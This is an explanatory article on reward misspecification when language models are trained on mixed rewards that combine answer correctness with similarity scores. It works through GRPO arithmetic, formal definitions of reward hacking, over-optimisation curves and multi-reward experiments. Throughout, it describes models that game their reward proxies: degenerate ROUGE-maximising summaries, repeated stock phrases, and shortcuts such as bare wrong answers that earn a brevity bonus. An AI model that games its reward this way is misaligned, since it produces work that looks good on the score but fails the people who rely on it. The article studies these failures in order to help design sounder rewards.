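# Reward misspecification when exact-match correctness is mixed with similarity scores for reasoning and rationale quality

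## What a mixed reward is and how it can reward the wrong answer

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score that training raises and the result its designers want. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, without needing to finish the race.

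Developers now train language models with rewards. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the response gets a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The model is called the policy, which means a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. When a question has a known right answer, a short program called the checker can supply the reward. The checker extracts the chosen option, label or final number from the response and compares it with the stored answer. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and this number is called the selection signal.

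A response usually holds more than an answer. There may be reasoning that leads up to the selection, and there may be a rationale, the explanation that the model gives for it. A soft score grades one of these texts, typically on a scale from 0 to 1. It can come from a similarity measure that compares the text with a reference, from a trained scoring model (a reward model), or from another language model acting as judge. A mixed reward adds everything up:

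R = w1 · correct + w2 · reasoning score + w3 · rationale score

Here "correct" is 0 or 1, and the developer picks the weights. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes the reward for reasoning models as a mixture of this kind, with further terms for format, safety and length. Bista advises that the answer term should usually dominate, but projects do not always follow this advice. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), a project on recognising emotions from several kinds of input, gives accuracy a weight of 4.0. It gives five other terms, for things like citing evidence and agreeing with annotated cues, a combined weight of 6.0. Every term runs from 0 to 1, so accuracy makes up 40 percent of the largest possible reward.

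### Why developers add soft scores

A selection signal on its own is sparse. A response of several hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) gets a single 0 or 1, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Hard questions make this worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares several responses to the same prompt. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that GRPO can't make a useful update when every response in a group gets the same mark. If a model solves a question 5 percent of the time and writes eight responses, all eight will be wrong about two times in three. A soft score can give those eight responses different marks, so GRPO can still compare them.

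Guessing is the other worry. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied training on multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess is right 50 percent of the time with two options, 25 percent with four and 10 percent with ten. They write the share of responses that get a reward in spite of flawed reasoning as

Pr(right answer, given flawed reasoning) × Pr(flawed reasoning)

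and model the first factor as (1 − λ) · s + λ/n. In this formula n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's lean towards the right option even when its reasoning is flawed, for instance because the other options are obviously silly. Suppose the reasoning is flawed in 60 percent of responses to four-option questions. With pure guessing, 15 percent of all responses get a reward they should not get. If guessing has a weight of only a half and s is 0.7, the figure rises to 28.5 percent.

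The second number depends mostly on how good the wrong options are, and experiments support this. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-7B, on two-option questions and tested it on ten-option ones. It scored 39.87 percent when the wrong option in each training question was the weakest available and 46.98 percent when it was the strongest. Writing better wrong options can therefore fix part of the guessing problem without a soft score.

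But that remedy leaves the quality of the reasoning unmeasured. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that training on answers alone raised accuracy across five benchmarks of questions with images, but did not change a stricter measure that also requires the reasoning to support the answer. Right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more common. The stricter measure was 47.4 percent after answer-only training and 54.7 percent after training that also ranked the correct responses against one another. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes the same problem in training a medical reasoning model, where the answers to complex multiple-choice problems were often easy to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds the problem in models that judge which of two responses is better, and adds a reward for similarity between the model's critique and a human one.

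A mixed reward can improve accuracy. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images using three equally weighted reward terms: one for correct formatting, one for an exact match with the right answer, and one for similarity between the model's reasoning steps and reference steps. For the similarity term, they convert each step into a vector and find the alignment between the two sequences that gives the smallest distance, letting one step match several. The score is exp(−distance), which is 1 for identical reasoning and falls towards 0 as the texts diverge. Mean accuracy over six datasets was 0.659 with formatting and exact match alone and 0.689 with the similarity term added, and accuracy rose on every dataset. Accuracy was measured separately from the reward,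 so the gain reflects more right answers and not just a higher training score.

### What the similarity measures compute

The experiments in later sections use a handful of similarity measures, both as rewards and as ways of evaluating the result.

- **Precision, recall and F1.** Precision is the share of the items in a response (words, facts, cited points) that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's items that the response covers. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low.
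- **Jaccard overlap.** The number of distinct words that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in at least one.
- **ROUGE-L.** The length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, expressed as precision, recall or F1.
- **Cosine similarity of embeddings.** An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 for the same direction, near 0 for unrelated ones.
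- **BERTScore.** A token-level version of the same idea. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, using embeddings that depend on context, and averages the best matches into precision, recall and F1.

Developers combine these freely. For example, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) compares reasoning texts using both embedding similarity and token-level F1. Small choices in the formula also matter. *From Ranking to Reasoning* (2025), on recommending web programming interfaces, adds a reasoning reward that gives precision and recall equal weight. A plain average of precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 is 0.55, whereas their F1 is 0.18, so a response that makes only one safe point scores fairly well under the average.

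None of the measures tests whether a text is true. For example, the response "the heart is enlarged" contradicts the reference "the heart is not enlarged", but all four of its words occur in the reference, in the same order. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 0.8, and both F1 and ROUGE-L are 0.89. Jaccard overlap is 0.8. Embedding measures recognise paraphrases that word counts miss, but they may still rate two clinical sentences about the same organ as similar when the sentences disagree.

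### One group of four responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, each response i gets a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the response carries this same advantage. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the advantage is positive if the response scored above the group mean and negative if it scored below. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

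Suppose the weights are now 0.4 for correctness, 0.3 for reasoning and 0.3 for the rationale. Correctness then has the same 40 percent share as in the emotion-recognition project. Four responses might score as follows.

| Response | Answer | Reasoning score | Rationale score | Mixed reward | Advantage | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 | +0.02 | +1 |
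| B | wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | +0.12 | −1 |
| C | correct | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.79 | +1.34 | +1 |
| D | wrong | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | −1.48 | −1 |

The group mean is 0.515 and the standard deviation is 0.206. Response C, which is correct and reasonably well explained, gets a large positive advantage, and D gets a large negative one, as intended. But the update also makes B more likely, even though B is wrong, and B's advantage is five times that of the correct response A. On correctness alone, B would have had an advantage of −1.

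The exact figures depend on the divisor used in the standard deviation. Here it is the group size, as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). A worked example in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) implies the group size minus one, which would give +0.02, +0.11, +1.16 and −1.28, with the same signs and order.

Adding the terms together hides the fact that A is a right answer explained badly and B is a wrong answer explained well. GRPO computes the advantage from only the totals, which are 0.52 for A and 0.54 for B. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves the general result that when the terms are summed before normalisation, the update depends on the total and not on how the terms traded off.

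### Ranking answers and ranking strategies

Response B overtook A because its lead of 0.7 on each of the two soft scores added 0.42 to its reward, while A gained only 0.40 for being correct. One repair is to make w1 larger than w2 + w3. Soft scores between 0 and 1 add at most w2 + w3, so any correct answer would then outrank any wrong answer to the same question. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the four rewards become 0.68, 0.36, 0.86 and 0.14. B's advantage drops to −0.54 and A's rises to +0.61.

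This gives "the answer term should dominate" a precise and useful meaning, but it guarantees less than it seems to. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into programs, notes that a high-variance component can dominate both the total reward and the advantage whatever the intended balance, and in a group with no correct response, the selection term is the same for every response, so its weight has no effect.

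Another gap would remain even with a perfect optimiser, because the guarantee holds for single answers, while training raises the average reward over many questions. For example, a reward with weight 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on one similarity score passes the test easily, since a correct answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. We can compare two strategies that a policy might settle into under this reward.

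| Strategy | Accuracy | Mean similarity | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the question, explain in its own way | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58 |
| Follow the style of the reference texts closely | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59 |

The second strategy earns a higher reward even though it gets ten more questions in every hundred wrong. No wrong answer outranked a right one to the same question. The second strategy still comes out ahead because the loss in accuracy falls on a tenth of the questions, while the gain in similarity is spread over all of them. With these weights, one point of similarity offsets a quarter of a point of accuracy, so a similarity gain of 0.45 can offset an accuracy loss of up to 0.1125.

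With a heavier weight on correctness, it takes a larger gain in similarity to offset a given loss of accuracy, but the loss can still be offset. With weights of 0.82 on correctness and 0.18 on similarity, the first strategy scores just ahead of the second, 0.582 to 0.581. But a third strategy with accuracy 0.59 and similarity 0.95 would earn 0.655 and beat both. A policy with accuracy 0.60 and similarity 0.95 would beat all three, and such a policy is mathematically possible. The trade-off matters only when imitating the reference competes with solving the question, for instance because the policy learns to imitate much more easily.

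A score of 0.59 really is better than 0.58 if the soft score faithfully measures explanation quality and the developer deliberately set the weights to reflect how much good explanations matter relative to correct answers. Neither condition is safe to assume. Developers often choose weights by searching for good validation results, as in the emotion-recognition project, and similarity to a reference is a proxy for explanation quality.

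### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this situation a formal definition. Write J1(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J2(π) for its average under another. The two functions form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

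Moving from π to π′ improves one score and worsens the other. If no such two policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition for language models, with J as the expected reward over prompts and responses. The two strategies in the table above fit this definition if J1 is the mixed reward and J2 is accuracy. Moving from the first strategy to the second raises J1 from 0.58 to 0.59 and lowers J2 from 0.60 to 0.50.

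Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than one the owner would prefer. Whether an incomplete reward is safe therefore depends on what it omits and on which policies are available.

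Their main theorem, however, shows that when the set of policies includes all those that choose at random, with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. A language model is a policy of this kind, so if the soft terms change the ranking of policies at all, the mixed reward and accuracy form a hackable pair at any positive weights.

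This result is probably less worrying than it first appears. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a criterion that only an equivalent of the true reward can meet is clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition strict, arguably too strict, and add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. For hacking to occur, a bad policy must exist and training must move towards it. Gulluk and Gevaert's medical-image reward is presumably part of a hackable pair too, yet accuracy rose. The theorem does rule out finding weights that make a mixed reward safe by construction. Finding out whether a given mixture does harm takes experiments that track accuracy separately.

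### Three faults behind the same numbers

Suppose a developer sees in the training log that response B was marked wrong but has a higher advantage than a correct response. At least three different faults would produce these same numbers.

The soft score may be flawed, in which case B's reasoning is poor and got 0.9 because it shares vocabulary with the reference or looks like a careful solution. Learned scores have this weakness too. Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, and used them to test the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. With a lenient threshold, the model accepted 46.4 percent of the wrong responses. A stricter threshold cut this to 18.1 percent, but the model then accepted only 62.4 percent of the correct ones.

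The soft score may also be fair and the combination flawed. Perhaps B reasoned very well until a slip in its last line, and a careful teacher would also give it 0.9. The sum then lets good reasoning make up for a wrong answer, even though the developer wanted right answers first. Li and colleagues show this fault almost in isolation by adding a reward for brevity to a reward for correctness. The brevity score is accurate because it is based on a token count. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model still gave a bare, wrong answer of eight tokens to a modular arithmetic problem that it solved when trained on correctness alone.

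The remaining possibility is a flawed checker. B's answer may have been right all along, in a form that the program failed to match, such as a list in a different order. On the same 750 responses, one rule-based checker from a popular training library recognised just 10.1 percent of the correct answers. Another from the same library recognised 68.4 percent and accepted no wrong ones. If this is what happened to B, the soft scores were the better guide, and the high advantage was an accident in the right direction. (A lucky guess is a different matter. There the checker reports a real match, and the limitation lies in what a match can reveal about the reasoning.)

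The distinction matters because fixing one problem does not fix the others. A better similarity measure helps with a flawed soft score, but not with a sum that gives similarity too much weight relative to accuracy. A gate, which counts the soft score only when the checker marks the answer correct, would stop the soft score from rewarding B's wrong answer. But if the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, the gate also removes the soft score, which was the only credit that response had received.

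## Early cases: summaries and dialogue trained on word overlap

Researchers ran into flawed soft scores years before they began combining them with answer checkers. Much of the early work was on summarisation, where there is no single right answer for a program to check. The usual automatic measure was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. Besides ROUGE-L, its variants include ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

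### 2017: higher overlap, less readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They began with supervised learning, training the model to predict each next word of the reference summary, then switched to reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words from its own probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. The update made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two and less likely if it was the lower.

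Paulus and colleagues warned that a model could raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries. They therefore also had five people score each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
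| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6. The most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing report trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and then into single words such as "In" and "And". That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same report. ROUGE doesn't check whether a sentence is complete, so a few extra common words probably add matches with little penalty. With ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

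Their remedy was to keep the supervised objective running alongside the reward:

L_mixed = γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_supervised

Each L is a loss, a quantity that training lowers. γ is 0.9984, but the supervised part isn't necessarily negligible, because γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses and so doesn't show their real shares. The supervised loss is low only if the model gives high probability to sentences that people wrote, which discourages fragments. Combining the losses lowered ROUGE-L by 2.2 of the 3.6 points but produced the best human ratings. Of the three models, the one with the highest ROUGE-L had the lowest human ratings.

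However, the ratings did not cover factual accuracy. In the combined model's summary of the same report, Jenson Button was a team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the report describes only one race in Bahrain, which Button missed.

### 2020: optimising ROUGE and a learned reward harder

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post human labellers would choose as better. They then varied how strongly they optimised policies against this model. Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large.

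To find out how far this could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model. The reward for a summary y of a post x was

R = reward model's score − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here π is the policy being trained and π_start is the supervised model it started from. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π_start, and a smaller β lets it move further. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines over-optimisation by this pattern, in which training on a proxy first improves the true objective and then harms it.

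The over-optimised summaries are easy to recognise. For a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a complaint and a plea for help. It used nearly the same phrases for posts about a broken fridge and an unpaid share of the rent. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but in a style that the reward model scored too highly.

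Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE directly with three reward models using best-of-N sampling, in which the starting model writes N summaries and the one that scores highest on the measure being tested is selected. This involves no training, but a larger N optimizes more strongly for the measure. They tested N up to 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller N when selecting by ROUGE than when selecting by any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower.

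The learned scores may have held up longer because they reflected more of the meaning. The larger reward model scored an original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped about 97 percent of the time, whereas even shuffling a summary's sentences hardly changes its ROUGE score. But in about 42 percent of comparisons, the same reward model made the odd mistake of scoring a post's title written twice above the title written once.

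ROUGE also became less informative as the policy improved. It agreed with labellers about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the policy trained on human feedback. Those pairs were harder to judge, since labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71 to 60 percent. But the reward model still agreed with labellers on 62 percent of them, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result for ROUGE. The policy had never trained on ROUGE, so a similarity measure can pass a check on a model's early outputs and be useless on later ones even if nobody has optimised it. It would be sensible to repeat such checks for the embedding scores that some current rewards use instead.

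### 2022: a curve for the rise and fall

Human ratings are too expensive to trace the whole path from improvement to decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

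They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) over responses y written by π

It is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as the two diverge. With d = √KL, the following curves fitted the change in gold score:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β (not the penalty weight above) sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n raises the gold score by 0.75 at a KL of 1 and by 1.00 at a KL of 4, its peak. The gain falls back to 0.75 at a KL of 9 and to zero at 16. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n,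 so the peak comes at about 150 candidates and the fall to 0.75 at about 22,000.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. The formula also held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, so it predicted results they had not used to choose it.

Part of the explanation for the shape is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly means picking lucky errors. If both quantities follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

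Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(error) )

points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. But the fraction never drops below zero, so this kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks and can't cause a decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and the proxy score keeps rising even after the extra length stops helping or becomes harmful. They expect this effect to account for most of β, but this is an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately.

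Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more comparison data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given KL. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

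They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy between stages of training. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the final gold score should be higher by β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that distances add up, neither of which they tested.

Because the design treats the gold model's scores as the truth, the experiments can't show what happens when the labels themselves don't reflect what people want.

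Later work extended the curve to other methods and tried to reduce over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation in these methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-model design to study groups of reward models in place of a single one. Li and colleagues, summarising later findings, note that the members of such a group share systematic errors, so the method reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but gave no explicit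 law for it.

### 2023: two scores and a limit on each

All of these experiments optimised one score at a time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied two together in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first version October 2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The two scores, METEOR and intent, both compare the generated line with the one in the dataset. METEOR measures how similar the wording is, and gives credit for synonyms as well as exact matches. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

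This reward combines a graded similarity score with a match-or-no-match term, which makes it the closest precursor to today's mixed rewards. But a category match is much weaker evidence of a good response than a correct answer is, since a question may be a good reply even where the person in the dataset made a statement.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already summed the same two scores with fixed weights, 0.25 for METEOR and 0.75 for intent, chosen using validation results. Moskovitz and colleagues objected that the best weights depend on how long training lasts. They also objected to early stopping as a safeguard, because each score may stop being useful at a different time.

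Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone, without a KL penalty, and in both cases a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the METEOR or intent score at the turning point the proxy point, because increases beyond it go with worse results. The evaluation score was an average of six automatic measures, three of overlap with the reference and three intended to capture diversity. No people rated the dialogue, and the researchers picked measures for which the rise and fall would occur. The experiment is therefore a fair test of remedies for over-optimisation, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

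The proxy points turned out to depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and its highest point, at a METEOR of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, differed from the two points they had found separately. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the two scores and let

quality = 2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy

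The last term means that the scores partly reward the same thing. If y stays at 0, quality peaks at x = 1, and by symmetry, if x stays at 0, it peaks at y = 1. Raising both to 1 gives a quality of 1, which is no better than raising x alone. Quality is highest, at 1.33, when both scores are two thirds, so limits measured one score at a time would be too high here.

Moskovitz and colleagues then replaced fixed weights with constraints. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as it can to the starting model while its average scores meet the two targets. Leaving out details of the implementation, training maximises

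−KL + μ₁ · (METEOR − 0.23) + μ₂ · (intent − 0.48)

The weights μ₁ and μ₂, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training. Each one rises while its score is below target and falls while the score is above it. A multiplier can become negative, and further increases in its score then lower the objective. With a fixed weight, an extra point of METEOR adds the same amount to the objective whether the score is far above the target or far below it.

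This method and a variant with minimum targets achieved higher evaluation scores than standard training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the fixed weights were chosen using ten preliminary runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. The variant with minimum targets scored slightly lower than the main method, possibly because its intent score kept rising past the proxy point. Another variant, which maximised the weighted sum under upper limits, was less stable and performed worse.

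Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, and the joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long as planned, the constrained policy also maintained its performance better than the one with fixed weights.

All this requires access to a trustworthy evaluation outside the reward, if only to locate the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the work with a search that adjusts the targets within a single run, though it sometimes settled on a local optimum. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, estimated the turning point several times and kept the most conservative estimate.

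When this idea is applied to a reward that includes correctness, only the soft scores need an upper limit. Increasing similarity to a reference beyond some level can plausibly do harm, but more correct answers are always better if the checker is sound. The constraint applies to averages over many responses, so it doesn't stop a particular wrong answer from earning a high soft score. It also doesn't guarantee correctness in practice, since a constrained method was among those that lost correctness in the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues.

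## How an easy reward displaces correctness: the 2026 multi-reward experiments

Unlike the summarisation and dialogue experiments, those by Li and colleagues used tasks with known right answers. They trained language models on a selection signal plus an extra reward that is easier to earn, such as a bonus for short responses. In most runs, the models earned the extra reward nearly every time but got far fewer answers right than models trained on correctness alone. The researchers built the extra rewards for the experiment and made them binary, so applying the results to graded similarity scores is an inference.

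### A shortcut and an honest attempt

The theory behind the experiments uses a small model of one prompt. A response earns P = 1 if its answer is right and A = 1 if it meets the condition for the extra reward. The policy chooses among three kinds of response: a useless one that earns nothing, a shortcut that always earns A, and an honest attempt at the question. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determine the probability of each outcome.

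| Response | Both rewards | Extra reward only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility η is the chance that a single response earns both rewards. The success rate ρ is the chance that a response is correct when it doesn't earn both rewards, so a low ρ means a hard question.

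A rule f(P, A) turns the two rewards into one number. It is symmetric if swapping the rewards makes no difference, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1), as with an equal sum. Under such a rule, we can compare the average rewards of the shortcut and the attempt directly. Both have the same chance η of earning f(1,1), which cancels. In the remaining cases the shortcut always gets f(0,1), while the attempt gets the same amount if it succeeds and f(0,0) if it fails. The shortcut is therefore ahead only when the attempt fails:

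average for shortcut − average for attempt = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

For example, let η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and f = (P + A)/2. The attempt is right 91 percent of the time and the shortcut 10 percent, but the shortcut earns a higher average reward, 0.55 compared with 0.505. The difference in average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045.

Theorem 1 extends this comparison to training. Suppose that f is symmetric, never falls when either reward rises, and is higher for one success than for none, and that η and ρ are both below 1. If GRPO's average update is applied repeatedly, the probability of the shortcut tends to 1 from any starting point. Li and colleagues simulated the example above, starting from a policy that chose the attempt 45 percent of the time and the shortcut 5 percent. The attempt became more common at first, but the shortcut then displaced it and reached 99 percent after 10,235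 updates.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the true value of a response is v₁P + v₂A, the attempt is worth more than the shortcut when ρ·v₁ > v₂. With v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = 0.1, the attempt in the example is worth 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19.

As expected, an optimiser prefers the option with the higher average reward. By the theorem, GRPO comes to prefer it even when starting from a policy that mostly solves the problem. But the result is about an infinitely long run, and the shift can be slow. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, one simulation needed about a million updates. The theorem also assumes that the shortcut always earns the extra reward, and it doesn't cover unequal weights.

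### Why a small weight may not protect correctness

One remedy is to give the extra reward a small weight. With a reward of w₁P + w₂A, the attempt earns (1 − η)(ρ·w₁ − w₂) more than the shortcut on average, and this difference is positive whenever w₂/w₁ is below ρ. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should therefore protect correctness on any question where ρ is above about 0.11.

GRPO doesn't follow this rule, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that four responses to a question are all wrong, and that their similarities to a reference text are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With a weight w on similarity, their rewards are 0.5w, 0.6w, 0.7w and 0.8w. The mean is 0.65w and the standard deviation is 0.112w, so the advantage of a response with similarity s is

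A = (w·s − 0.65w) / 0.112w = (s − 0.65) / 0.112

The weight w cancels, so the four advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same result for graded scores in any group whose responses all get the same answer reward. In their version, the weight still has a slight effect because the program adds 0.000001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows that the steepness of a length penalty cancels in the same way between two wrong answers.

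The weighting still favors correctness when a group contains both correct and wrong responses. If the first of the four responses were correct and the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards would be 0.95, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. The correct response would get an advantage of +1.73, and the wrong ones would get between −0.60 and −0.55. The problem therefore arises in groups with no correct response. Before training, Li and colleagues' two main models answered only 6.8 and 4.9 percent of the test questions correctly, so most groups of eight would contain no correct response. Soft scores let the model learn from such groups, but GRPO's normalization keeps the advantages just as large however small the weight on those scores.

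Li and colleagues calculated how large w₂/w₁ can be before the shortcut takes over, for the case where no response can earn both rewards.

| Success rate ρ | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with attempts | GRPO, starting mostly with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any w₂ smaller than w₁ is safe, and 0 means that the shortcut displaced correctness at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. Compared with a method without the division, GRPO tolerates a larger extra reward on easy questions but a smaller one on hard questions, and possibly none on hard questions if the shortcut is already common. A training set usually mixes easy and hard questions, so there may be no positive weight that is safe for all of them.

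Dr.GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), leaves out the division and uses reward minus group mean as the advantage. The four wrong answers above then get −0.015, −0.005, +0.005 and +0.015 at a weight of 0.1, and three times as much at 0.3, so the weight still affects the advantage. However, when Liu and colleagues removed the division in training a model to call software tools, the model failed to learn the required format, although correctness improved as much as with their own method, GDPO. Theorem 1 also applies to Dr.GRPO with an equal sum.

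*MO-GRPO* changes the division in a different way. It standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that a reward with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested it on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model's "translation" was simple English with no Japanese. MO-GRPO ended at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

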